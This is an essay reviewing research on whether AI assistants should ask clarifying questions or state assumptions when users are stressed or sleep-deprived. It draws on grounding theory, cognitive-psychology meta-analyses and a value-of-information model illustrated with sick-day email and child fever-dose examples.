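# When AI assistants should ask and when they should assume with distressed or exhausted users

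## Missing information and users with little capacity to supply it

People leave a great deal out of their requests. Someone who asks a friend what to pack for a trip need not mention the destination or the season if the friend already knows them, but an AI assistant usually does not. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on question answering over several turns, uses this packing question to show that the assistant must choose between giving a generic or possibly wrong answer at once and asking first, at the risk of annoying the user.

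The choice becomes harder when the user is frightened, grieving, ill or short of sleep. Such users may have little energy for questions and may also be badly placed to catch a mistake. They are not rare. In *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, Hadar Shoval, Refoua and colleagues (2026) surveyed 584 adults who use generative AI and found that 29.3 percent had turned to it for emotional support or advice on coping, as had 47.0 percent of those in severe distress. According to a Hebrew news report on the survey (Blizovsky, 2026), the respondents were Israeli and a single occasion was enough to count. Since everyone in the sample already used AI, the figures do not give the share of all distressed people who turn to it. They also leave out distressed users who want something else, such as a letter to a landlord, although those users' state matters just as much to how an assistant should reply.

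### Requests, questions and guesses

An *underspecified request* leaves out information that the right answer depends on. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, analysed 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. In some, the goal is unclear, as in "help me work on this text", which could mean translate it or summarise it. In others, the goal is clear but a detail is missing, such as the budget in a request for a laptop recommendation. Some of these omissions are careless, but *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that nobody can realistically foresee every detail an assistant will need.

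In one hypothetical request, an exhausted worker who needs a sick-day email types "tell my boss im not coming in, cant think". The goal is clear, but the worker has not said how formal the email should be, whether to give a reason, or whether the absence will last a day or a week. In another, a frightened parent asks at 4 a.m. how much medicine to give a feverish child. The right dose depends on the child's weight and the strength of the product, and the parent gives neither.

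When information is missing, the assistant can ask a *clarifying question*, such as how much the child weighs and what strength the label gives, or it can guess. A *silent assumption* is a guess that the assistant acts on without telling the user, as when it writes to the boss that the worker is ill and will be back tomorrow. A *stated assumption* is a guess that the assistant acts on and tells the user about, so that the user can correct it. For example, it might give the user a draft of the email with a note: "I've written this for today only and left out the reason. You can change either if that's wrong."

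A wrong assumption can be expensive if the assistant doesn't state it. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which compares how AI agents go about everyday tasks, gives the example of a traveller who relies on public transport, books accommodation based on an AI-written plan, and only then discovers that the plan assumes a car. More generally, *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) argues that a single best guess at an ambiguous query contains hidden assumptions about what the user meant, and that errors in those assumptions spread to later decisions.

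An assistant can also cover several possibilities instead of asking or assuming. When a simulated parent in Song and colleagues' tests asked how to limit a child's tablet use, one agent gave instructions for several devices without asking which one the family owned. That works tolerably well for tablets, but for the fever dose the assistant would have to give a table of weights and medicine strengths, and the parent would have to find the right row at four in the morning.

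*Degraded capacity* is a temporary loss of ability to explain, answer, choose or check, caused by distress or exhaustion. The term has no legal or diagnostic meaning, and the worker and the parent keep every right to decide for themselves. *Situationally-Induced Impairments and Disabilities Research* (Sarsenbayeva, Goncalves and Kostakos, 2019) applies a related idea from human-computer interaction, "situationally-induced impairments", to the effects of a person's surroundings on smartphone use. Degraded capacity comes from the user's own state instead. The four abilities need not fail together. A parent may read a label correctly and still be unable to judge whether the dose on the screen looks plausible. How much stress and sleep loss damage each ability is an empirical question.

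Distressed wording can also make an assistant less accurate when the request is missing no information. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite requests to email assistants to express frustration, stress, anxiety or urgency, while keeping the facts and the desired outcome the same. On a set of 90 email tasks, accuracy fell by 8.5 points from 90.7 percent. It fell by about as much on a second set, but that drop was not statistically significant. Emotional wording made no real difference when the assistant only had to look something up in an email archive. Hinting at a request instead of stating it hurt performance on all three sets of tasks. Because the messages were synthetic, the results show how sensitive the assistants are to wording, not how distressed people actually write.

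### A fact, a preference, or whether the user is safe

Zhang and colleagues sort missing information by which part of the task is unclear. Sorting it by what would fill the gap is more helpful for deciding whether to ask.

Some gaps can be filled only with a fact from the user, such as the child's weight or the strength on the label. The assistant can't work out the correct answer by reasoning, but the user can often find it by looking.

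Other gaps concern a preference, meaning which of several acceptable results the user would like. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on clarifying questions, builds its tasks on a similar contrast between hard requirements and preferences. In one task, a smart lock must be in place within a week, but the participant may install it or have someone else do it. The tone of the sick-day email is also a preference. A sensible default will often do, and the user can see from the draft whether it suits.

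A user may not yet have formed the preference an assistant asks about. Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, interviewed 17 young adults in the United States with mild to moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression about using chatbots to cope with difficult emotions. Some of them used a chatbot to turn jumbled thoughts into a clearer account before a hard conversation with someone close. They needed help working out what they wanted to say, so an assistant that waited for a precise instruction would have withheld that help.

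The last piece of missing information is whether the user is safe. "Cant think" most likely means the worker is tired, but it could also come from someone with a head injury or in a suicidal crisis. In the fever dose request, the child's safety is also uncertain, and the child may need a doctor more than a dose. Neither user mentions safety, and they may think it irrelevant or prefer not to discuss it. Guessing by likelihood works well enough for tone, but here it would lead the assistant to assume there is no danger and miss the rare case that could be fatal.

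One message can lack all of these, and the boundaries between them are not always clear. For example, a worker who does not know when they will recover cannot give the length of the absence as a fact and can only choose what to tell the boss.

### How speakers establish that they have understood each other

Psychologists who study conversation have a detailed account of how people deal with missing information. It starts from *common ground*, the knowledge and assumptions that speakers share. Paul Grice brought the term into the study of language use in lectures of 1967, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*. *Grounding* is the process of adding to common ground. Clark and Schaefer proposed the model in *Contributing to Discourse* (1989), and Clark and Brennan extended it to different purposes and media in *Grounding in Communication* (1991).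 By their definition, speaker and listener have grounded what was said once they mutually believe that the listener has understood it "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

In conversation, one person first presents an utterance, and the other then accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In a recorded conversation that Clark and Brennan discuss, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She responds with a short clarifying question, "have a car?", and answers no only after he says yes. He had spoken the words, but he hadn't succeeded in asking her anything until she understood him.

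How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what they are doing. In British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70 percent of the time, because a telephone number is useless unless every digit is right. The fever dose must be similarly exact, but a sick-day email can be roughly right.

People also try to minimise the total work both parties do in a conversation, which Clark and Brennan call the principle of least collaborative effort. A speaker will often say something rough and let the listener help, because that takes less combined effort than composing a perfect sentence alone. By this standard the worker's message is quite reasonable. Clark and Brennan add that formulating and producing an utterance takes effort from the speaker, while mistakes and their *repair* (noticing and correcting a misunderstanding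 after it has happened) take effort from both sides. An assistant that guesses instead of asking a clarifying question spares the user from having to formulate more, but risks a repair later.

The stated assumption has a counterpart in speech. A speaker who is unsure of a name may say it with a questioning tone and pause briefly. In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, a speaker tries "Annegra", the listener corrects it with one word, "Allegra", and the story continues.

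A silent assumption gives the user no such opening. It may even mislead, because people treat a relevant reply as evidence that the other party has understood. If an assistant works out a dose for the wrong strength of syrup, its reply looks just as relevant as a correct one.

### Two opposed arguments

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, has a clause on when to ask and when to assume. The clause, quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), says that trivial questions may waste a user's "time and cognitive bandwidth" and that it may be better to state an assumption the user can correct. It also warns that a wrong assumption may lead to something irreversible, such as sending an ex a text meant for a spouse. The clause concerns users in general. Both warnings seem to matter more for a user with degraded capacity (a "depleted user" for short), so one can use them to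 argue either for asking such users less or for asking them more.

The argument for asking less runs as follows.

1. Answering a question costs a depleted user more than it costs a rested one.
2. The answers a depleted user gives are less reliable.
3. The user can correct a wrong guess afterwards.
4. So an assistant should ask a depleted user less than it would ask a rested one, and guess more.

In the sick-day email example, asking "what tone would you like?" requires the kind of thought the worker has just reported being unable to manage. When answers are unreliable, the user also spends more effort on the question and the assistant learns less from it. A misread label is arguably worse than no label, because the assistant will calculate confidently from a wrong number. But the argument depends mostly on how easily mistakes can be corrected. Seeing that a draft is too stiff is less work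 than describing the right tone in advance, and a worker who reads the draft before it goes out can fix it in a few words. A parent who has already given the medicine cannot correct the dose. Clark and Brennan note that some repairs are impossible, and the argument has little to offer in those cases.

The argument for asking more starts from the same user.

1. Depleted users leave more out of their requests.
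2. They are less likely to notice a wrong guess.
3. They may suffer more from one.
4. So an assistant should ask a depleted user more than it would ask a rested one, and guess less.

Some indirect evidence supports the claim that depleted users leave more out. Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, sorted 16,447 requests for advice by phrasing. One style, vague and personal with few specifics, made up 46 percent of requests about relationships and emotions, compared with 14 percent of all requests in the collection used to build the classification and 21 percent in a second collection. But the researchers did not measure distress, and they excluded healthcare, so the data included nothing like the fever dose example. The pattern may instead arise because emotional subjects are hard to describe specifically in any state of mind. Even if the claim is true, it supports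 asking only up to a point, since an assistant can hardly ask ten questions of a depleted user who left out ten things.

Distressed or exhausted users are less able to check an assistant's work, so they are less likely to notice a wrong guess. An error that nobody catches early may grow. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) found in logs of conversations between people and assistants that early failures of grounding predict later breakdowns. A wrong guess can also hurt these users more, since the worker who cannot think is poorly placed to handle an annoyed reply from the boss, and a parent alone at night may have nobody at hand to question the dose.

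The two arguments agree about the user's condition but differ on whether the user can be relied on to notice and correct a wrong guess. That may depend on what the assistant guessed. Anyone who glances at a draft can see that its greeting is too formal, but a parent can catch a wrong assumption about the strength of a syrup only if the assistant states it and the parent compares it with the bottle.

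Recommendations also still need checking after an assistant has asked questions. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, half of the 180 participants answered two clarifying questions before they saw the assistant's recommendation, and the other half saw a recommendation straight away. Those who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendation and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it broke a requirement in their instructions. The researchers did not recruit people in distress, so it is unclear whether tired or frightened users would also check less after answering questions, or whether they would check little in any case.

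## What distress and exhaustion do to answering, choosing and checking

Stress and lack of sleep impair some mental abilities much more than others, so whether an assistant should ask or guess depends partly on which abilities each requires of the user. The five that matter here are putting a need into words, answering a question, choosing between options, noticing an error and correcting it. The last two make up checking, but a person can sometimes do one without the other. For example, a parent may notice that a dose looks wrong but be unable to say what should change.

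Most of the evidence comes from experiments on healthy volunteers. Researchers typically cause acute stress by having them give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of judges, or hold a hand in ice water. They usually cause exhaustion by keeping people awake for a night. They often report the result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. If stress lowers scores by a *g* of 0.2, the average stressed person does worse than about 58 percent of unstressed people, compared with 50 percent if stress had no effect. At a *g* of 0.6, the figure is about 73 percent. These effect sizes apply only roughly to people in real trouble, who usually can't be sure it will end soon, as volunteers with a hand in ice water can.

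### Putting a need into words

The evidence here comes mostly from interviews. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 dialysis patients at a hospital in Guangzhou for *Exploring Factors Related to Self-Advocacy Among Patients Receiving Maintenance Hemodialysis in China*. One had a very uncomfortable leg and said, "I don't know how to put it into words." Another planned questions at home but forgot them during the weighing, blood pressure checks and doctor's round. Patients also said little for reasons other than illness and overload. One spoke the Teochew dialect among staff who mostly spoke Cantonese or Mandarin, and others were afraid of annoying busy nurses. An assistant removes some of these obstacles, but the patient with the uncomfortable leg would have just as much trouble describing it in writing.

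Anxiety can also keep people from asking questions. *Advanced cancer patients' understanding of prognostic information* (Derry, Reid and Prigerson, 2019) reviews a study in which patients with an anxiety disorder were less likely than others to feel comfortable asking about their health. Clinics sometimes hand out lists of suggested questions, but Derry et al. warn that distressed patients may find these lists particularly hard to use.

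Explaining a problem may itself use up mental capacity. *Writing about a stressful experience can impair visual working memory* reports an experiment in which people were randomly assigned to write about either an unresolved stressful experience or a neutral subject. Those who wrote about the stressful experience did worse on a later test of memory and attention. A user who has just typed out what went wrong may therefore be less ready for a follow-up question than their fluent message suggests, although nobody in the experiment was writing to get help.

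### Answering a question

To answer a question, a person has to hold it in mind while finding the answer. That takes working memory, which keeps a small amount of information available for a few seconds. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, a 2016 meta-analysis by Shields et al., pooled 51 studies with 2,486 participants and found that stress lowered working memory by 0.197 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). The loss was 0.303 on tasks that pushed people towards the limit of what they could hold in mind, but only 0.049 on easier tasks, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

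Answering "What strength is on the label?" is an easy task by this standard, but answering a message that asks for the child's weight, age, temperature, last dose and other medicines all at once may not be. The meta-analysis therefore gives little support to the idea that every question is too much for a stressed user. Derry and colleagues cite a study outside the laboratory in which a stressful event during the day lowered working memory in adults aged 65 and over by about as much as six years of ageing.

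Many questions also require the user to remember something. *The Effects of Acute Stress on Episodic Memory* (Shields, Sazma and colleagues, 2017) combined 113 studies with 6,216 participants and found that stress just before or during recall made it worse, especially for emotional material. Studies with that result were more likely to be published, but the effect remained after a statistical correction for this. Stress did not significantly harm new learning overall, but it did when it began more than about 22 minutes beforehand. Stress shortly after learning improved memory if it occurred in the same surroundings as the learning. A frightened parent may struggle to recall when they gave the last dose, and an assistant would do better to ask them to read a label than to remember what it says.

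Sleep loss has a larger effect on learning. The meta-analyses in *Sleep Deprivation and Memory* found that a lack of sleep before learning reduced later memory (*g* = 0.621) more than a lack of sleep afterwards (*g* = 0.277). The paper also cites earlier work in which sleep loss had a large effect on attention but no significant effect on the accuracy of reasoning. *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* found a similar pattern by testing several abilities in the same volunteers, whose alertness and sustained attention fell more than their working memory. So an exhausted parent may understand why the strength of a syrup matters and still misread the number.

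Assistants may also ask users what a doctor told them, and patients remember little of that even on an ordinary day. *Communication and patient participation influencing patient recall of treatment discussions* (Richard, Glaser and Lussier, 2016) cites earlier findings that patients immediately forget 40 to 80 percent of what a consultation covers. In their own study, the researchers recorded routine visits by 159 Canadian patients with high blood pressure, diabetes or abnormal blood fats, and gave them a questionnaire straight afterwards. For each medicine, doctor and patient had discussed an average of 2.5 out of six topics, such as how to take it and its side effects, and patients correctly recalled an average of fewer than one. The scoring was strict, since patients got zero for any medicine they couldn't name, and they named fewer than half. But most of the medicines were not new to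 them. The study did not measure distress.

Distress seems to make recall worse. In one study that Derry and colleagues review, patients with advanced cancer rated their anxiety before an appointment about scan results, and afterwards reported whether the scan showed their disease was worse, stable or better. Very anxious patients were less likely to give the same answer as their clinician. Patients with bad news were also less accurate. Since bad news and anxiety may go together, and some patients may prefer not to repeat bad news, the study cannot show that anxiety alone caused the errors. The findings are still a good reason for an assistant to ask a worried patient for the letter or test report instead of a summary from memory.

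### Choosing between options

Stress reduces cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch from one way of looking at a problem to another. The 2016 meta-analysis estimates this loss at a *g* of 0.300, but from only six studies with 280 participants, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 0.6. The effects of stress on decisions are less consistent. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* summarises a separate meta-analysis in which stress significantly changed decisions under uncertainty only where chasing rewards and taking risks was a bad strategy.

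Research on tired people is similarly mixed. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* reviewed 25 studies, 16 of which linked sleep loss to worse decisions. Several short nights sometimes did more harm than one sleepless night. In one study, short nights left people less able to combine information from several sources, a concern for anyone designing for new parents or carers. But *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* found no consistent tendency for deprived people, including those short of sleep, to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later.

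One experiment helps to explain the inconsistency. *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences* reports that a sleepless night didn't change people's attitudes to risk and loss or make them slower to decide. But when choosing between possible gains, they relied less on the information needed to find the best option and more on whatever was enough to find an acceptable one. If this holds more widely, tired users want the same things as usual but are worse at picking the option that provides them. The damage also seems to be temporary, since *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* (2026) found that even a short sleep undid part of it.

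### Noticing and correcting an error

The argument for guessing relies on users catching wrong guesses. Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, tested how well people judge their own work after a night without sleep. They randomly assigned 182 healthy adults to stay awake or sleep normally, then had them take five short tests on a phone at three points during the next day and rate their performance after each one. They counted a rating as accurate if it fell on the same side of the median as the person's actual score. Sleep-deprived participants rated themselves accurately 55 percent of the time and rested participants 59 percent, while chance would give 50 percent.

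Tired people gave themselves lower marks, so they did realise that they were doing worse in general. They couldn't tell a good result from a bad one, but rested people were also close to chance. As Sundelin and colleagues point out, this left little room for sleep loss to make this judgement worse. Participants also rated whole tests, so the study does not show whether they would have spotted a particular mistake.

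Recordings of brain activity come closer to that. When people make a mistake, the front of the brain normally produces an electrical signal almost at once. *Neurophysiology of Sleep-Deprivation Part 1* (2026), a systematic review, found that sleep loss often weakens this signal, while results are more mixed for a later signal linked to awareness of the error. *Errors and Action Monitoring* describes an experiment in which one sleepless night weakened the early signal even on easy trials, where people made no more errors than usual, so their monitoring had become less sensitive before their performance declined.

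All of this concerns people's own mistakes, but a user checking an assistant's reply has to find someone else's, usually by reading. In an experiment that Derry and colleagues describe, volunteers watched film clips that made them afraid, angry or sad, or that left their mood unchanged. They then read a consent form for a clinical trial while a device tracked their eyes. The frightened and angry readers spent longer on the details of the procedures, yet all three emotional groups understood the trial's benefits less well than the neutral group. A frightened parent who rereads a dose calculation three times may therefore still miss an error in it.

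Correction is the least studied of the five. It requires the user to stop going along with the wrong version and supply a better one. The 2016 meta-analysis found that stress improved people's ability to stop a habitual response (*g* = 0.296) but impaired their ability to ignore distractions (*g* = −0.208). Dang (2017) objected in a commentary that the meta-analysis had put many of the tests in the wrong category. Shields (2017) replied that the categories were based on earlier research. Until this dispute is settled, it would be rash to conclude that stress makes people quicker to stop a mistaken assistant.

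In the dialysis interviews, patients sometimes didn't object even when they knew something was wrong. One could not keep up with the doctor and "could only nod" and say okay. Another agreed to instructions that were impossible to follow in full, fearing that the nurse would treat uncooperative patients differently. People have less reason to fear offending an assistant, but a user who can't keep up with a long reply may well type "ok thanks" for the same reason the first patient nodded.

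### Tiredness the conversation causes

The conversation itself can also tire the user, and designers often defend short dialogues by appealing to "decision fatigue", the idea that each choice a person makes leaves them worse at the next. The theory behind it, *ego depletion*, is that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. In the best-known early experiment, by Baumeister and colleagues (1998), people who had to eat radishes while resisting freshly baked cookies gave up sooner on an unsolvable puzzle. A 2010 meta-analysis by Hagger and colleagues combined 198 such tests and found an average effect of 0.62 on a scale almost identical to *g*.

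Large replications then found almost no effect. In 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same procedure on 2,141 people and found an effect size of 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. Defenders of the theory objected that the task had not been tiring enough. In 2021, Vohs, a long-standing researcher of ego depletion, and colleagues published a test they had organised in 36 laboratories with 3,531 participants, which found an effect size of 0.06. Another replication that year, with 12 laboratories and a different pair of tasks, found a statistically significant effect, but it was only 0.10.

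A famous study of Israeli parole hearings has similar problems. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported in 2011 that favourable rulings fell from about 65 percent to almost zero during a session, and recovered after a meal break. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer, who usually do worse, tended to come up just before the breaks.

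After the failed replications, the evidence supports at most a small after-effect from short bouts of self-control. This does not justify telling a designer that a user has, say, three answers left. The effects of a sleepless night were found in different experiments, so the failed replications do not cast doubt on them. The replications also provide little evidence about people at the end of a twelve-hour shift.

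There is better evidence that a complicated conversation interferes with a choice made during it. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) reports a preregistered study in which a chatbot asked each of 1,648 participants one of two sets of questions before they made an unrelated decision. One set had simple yes-or-no questions about their tastes. The other had them compare options defined in terms of each other, such as a third performer who plays as many shows as the second for half the pay of the first, and then remember the details of a fourth. Participants found the complicated questions much more demanding, by 0.85 to 1.08 standard deviations.

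The complicated questions also made some people easier to sway by wording. Pilli and Nallur tested three framing effects, in which people choose differently depending on how the options are described. On their measure of the difference between groups' choices, the effect for a risky choice rose from 0.205 after simple questions to 0.730 after complicated ones. For a choice between public transport and a car, it rose from 0.225 to 0.567. The third framing effect did not grow significantly, and neither did people's preference for leaving things as they are. Participants still had to remember the fourth performer's details when they chose, so the experiment shows the effect of holding information in mind, not how long tiredness lasts afterward. For an assistant, the danger is a question that makes the user keep track of too much, and the experiment does not show that several simple questions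 would have the same effect.

### Who has degraded capacity

Degraded capacity is easy to confuse with other conditions that call for different responses, such as legal incapacity. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions unless someone shows that an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a decision. The experiments above don't suggest that ordinary stress or one bad night impairs people nearly that much.

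Low literacy, unlike distress or exhaustion, is long-lasting. A person who has difficulty reading will still have it after a good night's sleep, but may judge the options very well once someone explains them plainly. Low literacy can occur together with distress or exhaustion, and short sentences help with all three.

Brevity is the trait most likely to be mistaken for degraded capacity, because an assistant can see that a message is short. Suppose a pharmacist types "paracetamol 120/5, 14 kg, dose?" The message is shorter than the frightened parent's and has no proper sentence in it, but it gives the strength and the weight. The pharmacist's capacity is not degraded under the definition, since they have only left out what another professional would not need. Soothing words and a single gentle question would irritate the pharmacist and slow them down.

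Suppose a man whose wife died two days ago, and who has barely slept since, writes three clear, well-organised paragraphs asking which of two pension options to take by Friday. He may still be much worse than usual at comparing the options or spotting a wrong assumption about his age. If so, he has degraded capacity, but his writing does not show it. Grief alone does not establish degraded capacity, since some bereaved people handle paperwork as well as ever. The definition works in both cases, but only someone who knows the writer's state can apply it.

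Trained people who meet patients face to face often miss their distress. Derry and colleagues cite several studies in which doctors were poor at detecting serious distress, and they suggest that patients who feel stunned or numb may be especially hard to recognise. Some patients also hide their distress. *Navigating Concurrent Diagnoses With Cancer and Mental Health Disorder* (Jørgensen, Scredi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 11 Danish cancer patients who also had a mental health or neurodevelopmental condition. Patients said that they kept quiet about their mental health because of stigma, and that staff overlooked their distress or took it for a normal reaction to cancer.

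### Whether an assistant can tell

Language models are reasonably good at identifying text that sounds stressed. For *Dreaddit* (2019), Turcan and McKeown had crowd workers label passages from Reddit according to whether the writer seemed stressed. BERT, an early language model, found 87 percent of the passages labelled as stressed, and about a quarter of the passages it flagged were false alarms. Current models are far more capable and may well match such labels more closely. But the labels record how a stranger reads a passage, so a model could reproduce every one of them and still miss distress that doesn't show in the writing.

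False alarms also become more common where distress is rarer. About half of the passages in the *Dreaddit* test were stressed, and BERT wrongly flagged roughly 30 percent of the rest. Suppose the same error rates held for an assistant that received one stressed message in ten. Out of 1,000 messages, it would correctly flag 87 and wrongly flag about 270, so three out of four flags would be wrong. A better detector would improve on this, but the rarer the condition, the lower its false alarm rate has to be. (Detecting suicide risk, which is rarer still, raises further problems.)

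The course of a conversation can also give clues to a user's state. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) examined more than 84,000 conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini about money and health, looking for users who repeated a request or asked the assistant to clarify its answer. The paper treats both as signs of difficulty, not as measurements of mental load. These signs were more common when people were researching, comparing options or learning something new than when they were just looking something up. A user who asks the same thing twice may therefore be exhausted, have a hard problem or have received a bad answer. A simpler reply is worth trying in each case, so the assistant hardly needs to know which is true.

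Typing errors are a weak sign of exhaustion because they may also come from a small keyboard, dyslexia or a second language. Typing rhythm may be a better one. In a 2011 study of 12 people, Epp, Lippold and Mandryk used the timing of keystrokes to recognise several states, including tiredness, with accuracies between 77 and 88 percent. An assistant that receives only the finished message doesn't have these timings, and collecting them would mean monitoring users more closely than many would accept.

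The time of day is also a weak sign of distress or exhaustion. A message sent at 4 a.m. may come from a desperate parent or from a nurse who slept all day and is halfway through a night shift. Users who write during the day may be exhausted too. *Quantifying Cognitive Impairment After Sleep Deprivation at Different Times of Day* found that people who had been up all night had more lapses of attention the next day, and found no change between morning, midday and afternoon. An assistant that became careful only at night would miss a parent who writes at noon after being up until dawn.

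The best cue is usually what users say about themselves. In the study by Sundelin and colleagues, people who had missed a night's sleep typically rated their sleepiness at 7 or 8 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3 to 5 for those who had slept. They knew they were tired, even though they could not tell how well they had done. An assistant should therefore give much more weight to the worker's words "cant think" than to the missing apostrophe. Many users will not mention their condition, and an assistant that waits to be told will treat the widower as though he had slept.

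## Weighing a question against a guess

An assistant often can't tell how tired or frightened a user is, but it still has to choose between asking and guessing. One way to compare them is to calculate the *value of information*, which is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning something before acting. This is the best outcome the assistant can expect after hearing the answer, averaged over the answers the user might give, minus the best outcome it can expect if it acts now. The question is worth asking only if this difference is greater than the burden of asking it.

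Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the worker with the sick-day email wants only today off, and a 30 percent chance that they want the whole week. The right draft is worth 10 and the wrong one 4. The best guess, a draft for today, is worth 8.2 on average (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4). If the assistant asks first, it will write the right draft, which is worth 10. Asking therefore adds 1.8, so the assistant should ask only if the burden of answering is less than 1.8 on the same scale.

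A question is useful only if the answer could change what the assistant does. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sweet maker whose records contain old prices. Correcting the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the most profitable recipe, so a planner loses nothing by not asking about it. Correcting the price of maltose does change the recipe. Tang and colleagues put pairs of facts like this into 43 planning tasks, where both facts sounded equally important but only one affected the best plan. Four language models were only slightly better at uncovering the facts that mattered (39 to 52 percent) than those that didn't (32 to 41 percent).

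The idea is much older than AI assistants. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models and traces it to a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer and a 1966 paper by Howard.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this kind of reasoning to office software. (In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the program can take the lead.) Several of its 12 principles concern guessing and asking. A program should consider how uncertain it is about the user's goals and ask about the important uncertainties, but weigh this against the risk of bothering someone needlessly. It should also limit the harm from poor guesses and make its results easy to refine. When it is unsure, it should prefer to do less and get it right.

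Horvitz's test program, LookOut, read each email that a user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was moderate, LookOut asked the user, and if it was high, LookOut filled in an appointment for the user to check. When LookOut could not work out the day, it opened the calendar to the most likely week.

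The thresholds come from comparing expected values. If an unwanted action harms the user by 1 and a wanted one benefits them by 3, acting is better than doing nothing once the probability that they want it exceeds 1/(1 + 3), or 25 percent. Asking usually does less harm than an unwanted action but helps less than a wanted one, so it is the best option in the middle range of probabilities.

Horvitz noted that these thresholds depend on the user's situation. The program should be surer before it acts when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted action is worse then. If the user is in a rush, failing to help is worse, so the program should act on weaker evidence.

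Unlike LookOut, a chat assistant responds to a request, so doing nothing is rarely an option. The remaining threshold is between asking and acting.

### A worked example

The hypothetical numbers below show how exhaustion moves that threshold. They measure only downsides, and a correct guess scores zero.

- *p* is the chance that the guess is right.
- *L* is the loss if the guess is wrong and nobody corrects it.
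- *d* is the chance that the user notices a wrong guess in time.
- *r* is the cost to the user of repairing it.
- *c* is the cost to the user of answering a question.
- *e* is the chance that the answer misleads the assistant.

The assistant's guess is wrong with probability 1 − p. The user then either notices the error and loses r, or misses it and loses L, so the expected loss from guessing is (1 − p)[d·r + (1 − d)·L]. If the assistant asks, the user always loses c, and also loses L if the answer misleads, so the expected loss from asking is c + e·L. In both cases below, the guess has a 70 percent chance of being right.

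| Case and user | L | d | r | c | e | Cost of guessing | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case, rested | 20 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.87 | 1.00 | Guess |
| First case, exhausted | 20 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 0.05 | 3.84 | 3.00 | Ask |
| Second case, rested | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.65 | 1.00 | Ask |
| Second case, exhausted | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.05 | 1.65 | 2.50 | Guess |

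In the first case, exhaustion makes asking the better choice, even though questions burden the exhausted user twice as much and sometimes produce wrong answers. This is because the exhausted user misses six in ten wrong guesses, while the rested user misses one in ten. Those missed errors account for 3.6 of the 3.84.

In the second case, the error is less serious and both users are equally likely to miss it, as might happen with an assumption buried in a long travel plan. Exhaustion then only makes questions harder to answer and the answers less reliable, so it makes guessing the better choice.

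The premises of the two opposing arguments are claims about these quantities. According to the argument for asking less, exhaustion raises c and e, but users can still correct a wrong guess, so d stays high and r stays low. According to the argument for asking more, exhaustion lowers p and d and raises L.

Most of these claims are compatible, but the two arguments conflict over d, the share of wrong guesses the user notices, and the experiments on sleep loss leave its size uncertain. In the first case, guessing would be better for the exhausted user too if they noticed more than about 56 percent of wrong guesses instead of 40 percent. An assistant may be able to raise d by stating its assumption when it guesses.

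The example keeps p the same for both users, which leaves out the claim that exhausted people write vaguer requests. In the second case, if the exhausted user's message were so vague that the guess was right only half the time, the expected loss from guessing would be 2.75 and asking would again be better.

An assistant that doesn't know whether the user is exhausted can still use these numbers to decide whether to ask. In the first case, asking is worse than guessing by 0.13 if the user is rested, and guessing is worse than asking by 0.84 if the user is exhausted. The assistant should therefore ask if it thinks the chance that the user is exhausted is above about 13 percent. In the second case, it should ask if that chance is below about 43 percent. Exhaustion is hard to detect, but a rough estimate may often be enough.

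When L is very large, the effort of answering or repairing hardly matters. The choice then depends on whether (1 − p)(1 − d), the chance of a wrong guess that nobody notices, is larger than e, the chance of a misleading answer. With the exhausted user's numbers from the first case, these are 18 percent and 5 percent, so the assistant should ask a tired parent for the strength of the syrup even though the parent may misread the label. If the parent had more than an 18 percent chance of misreading it, guessing would be less risky, but neither risk would be acceptable for a child's medicine.

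### Estimating the quantities

A real assistant has to estimate these numbers, and most research has concentrated on p. Some requests are ambiguous in principle but have a *dominant reading*, an interpretation much more likely than any other. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, give the example "She's from Boston", which typically means Boston, Massachusetts, rather than Boston, Georgia. They also point out that a model may be unsure because it lacks knowledge, in which case asking the user won't help.

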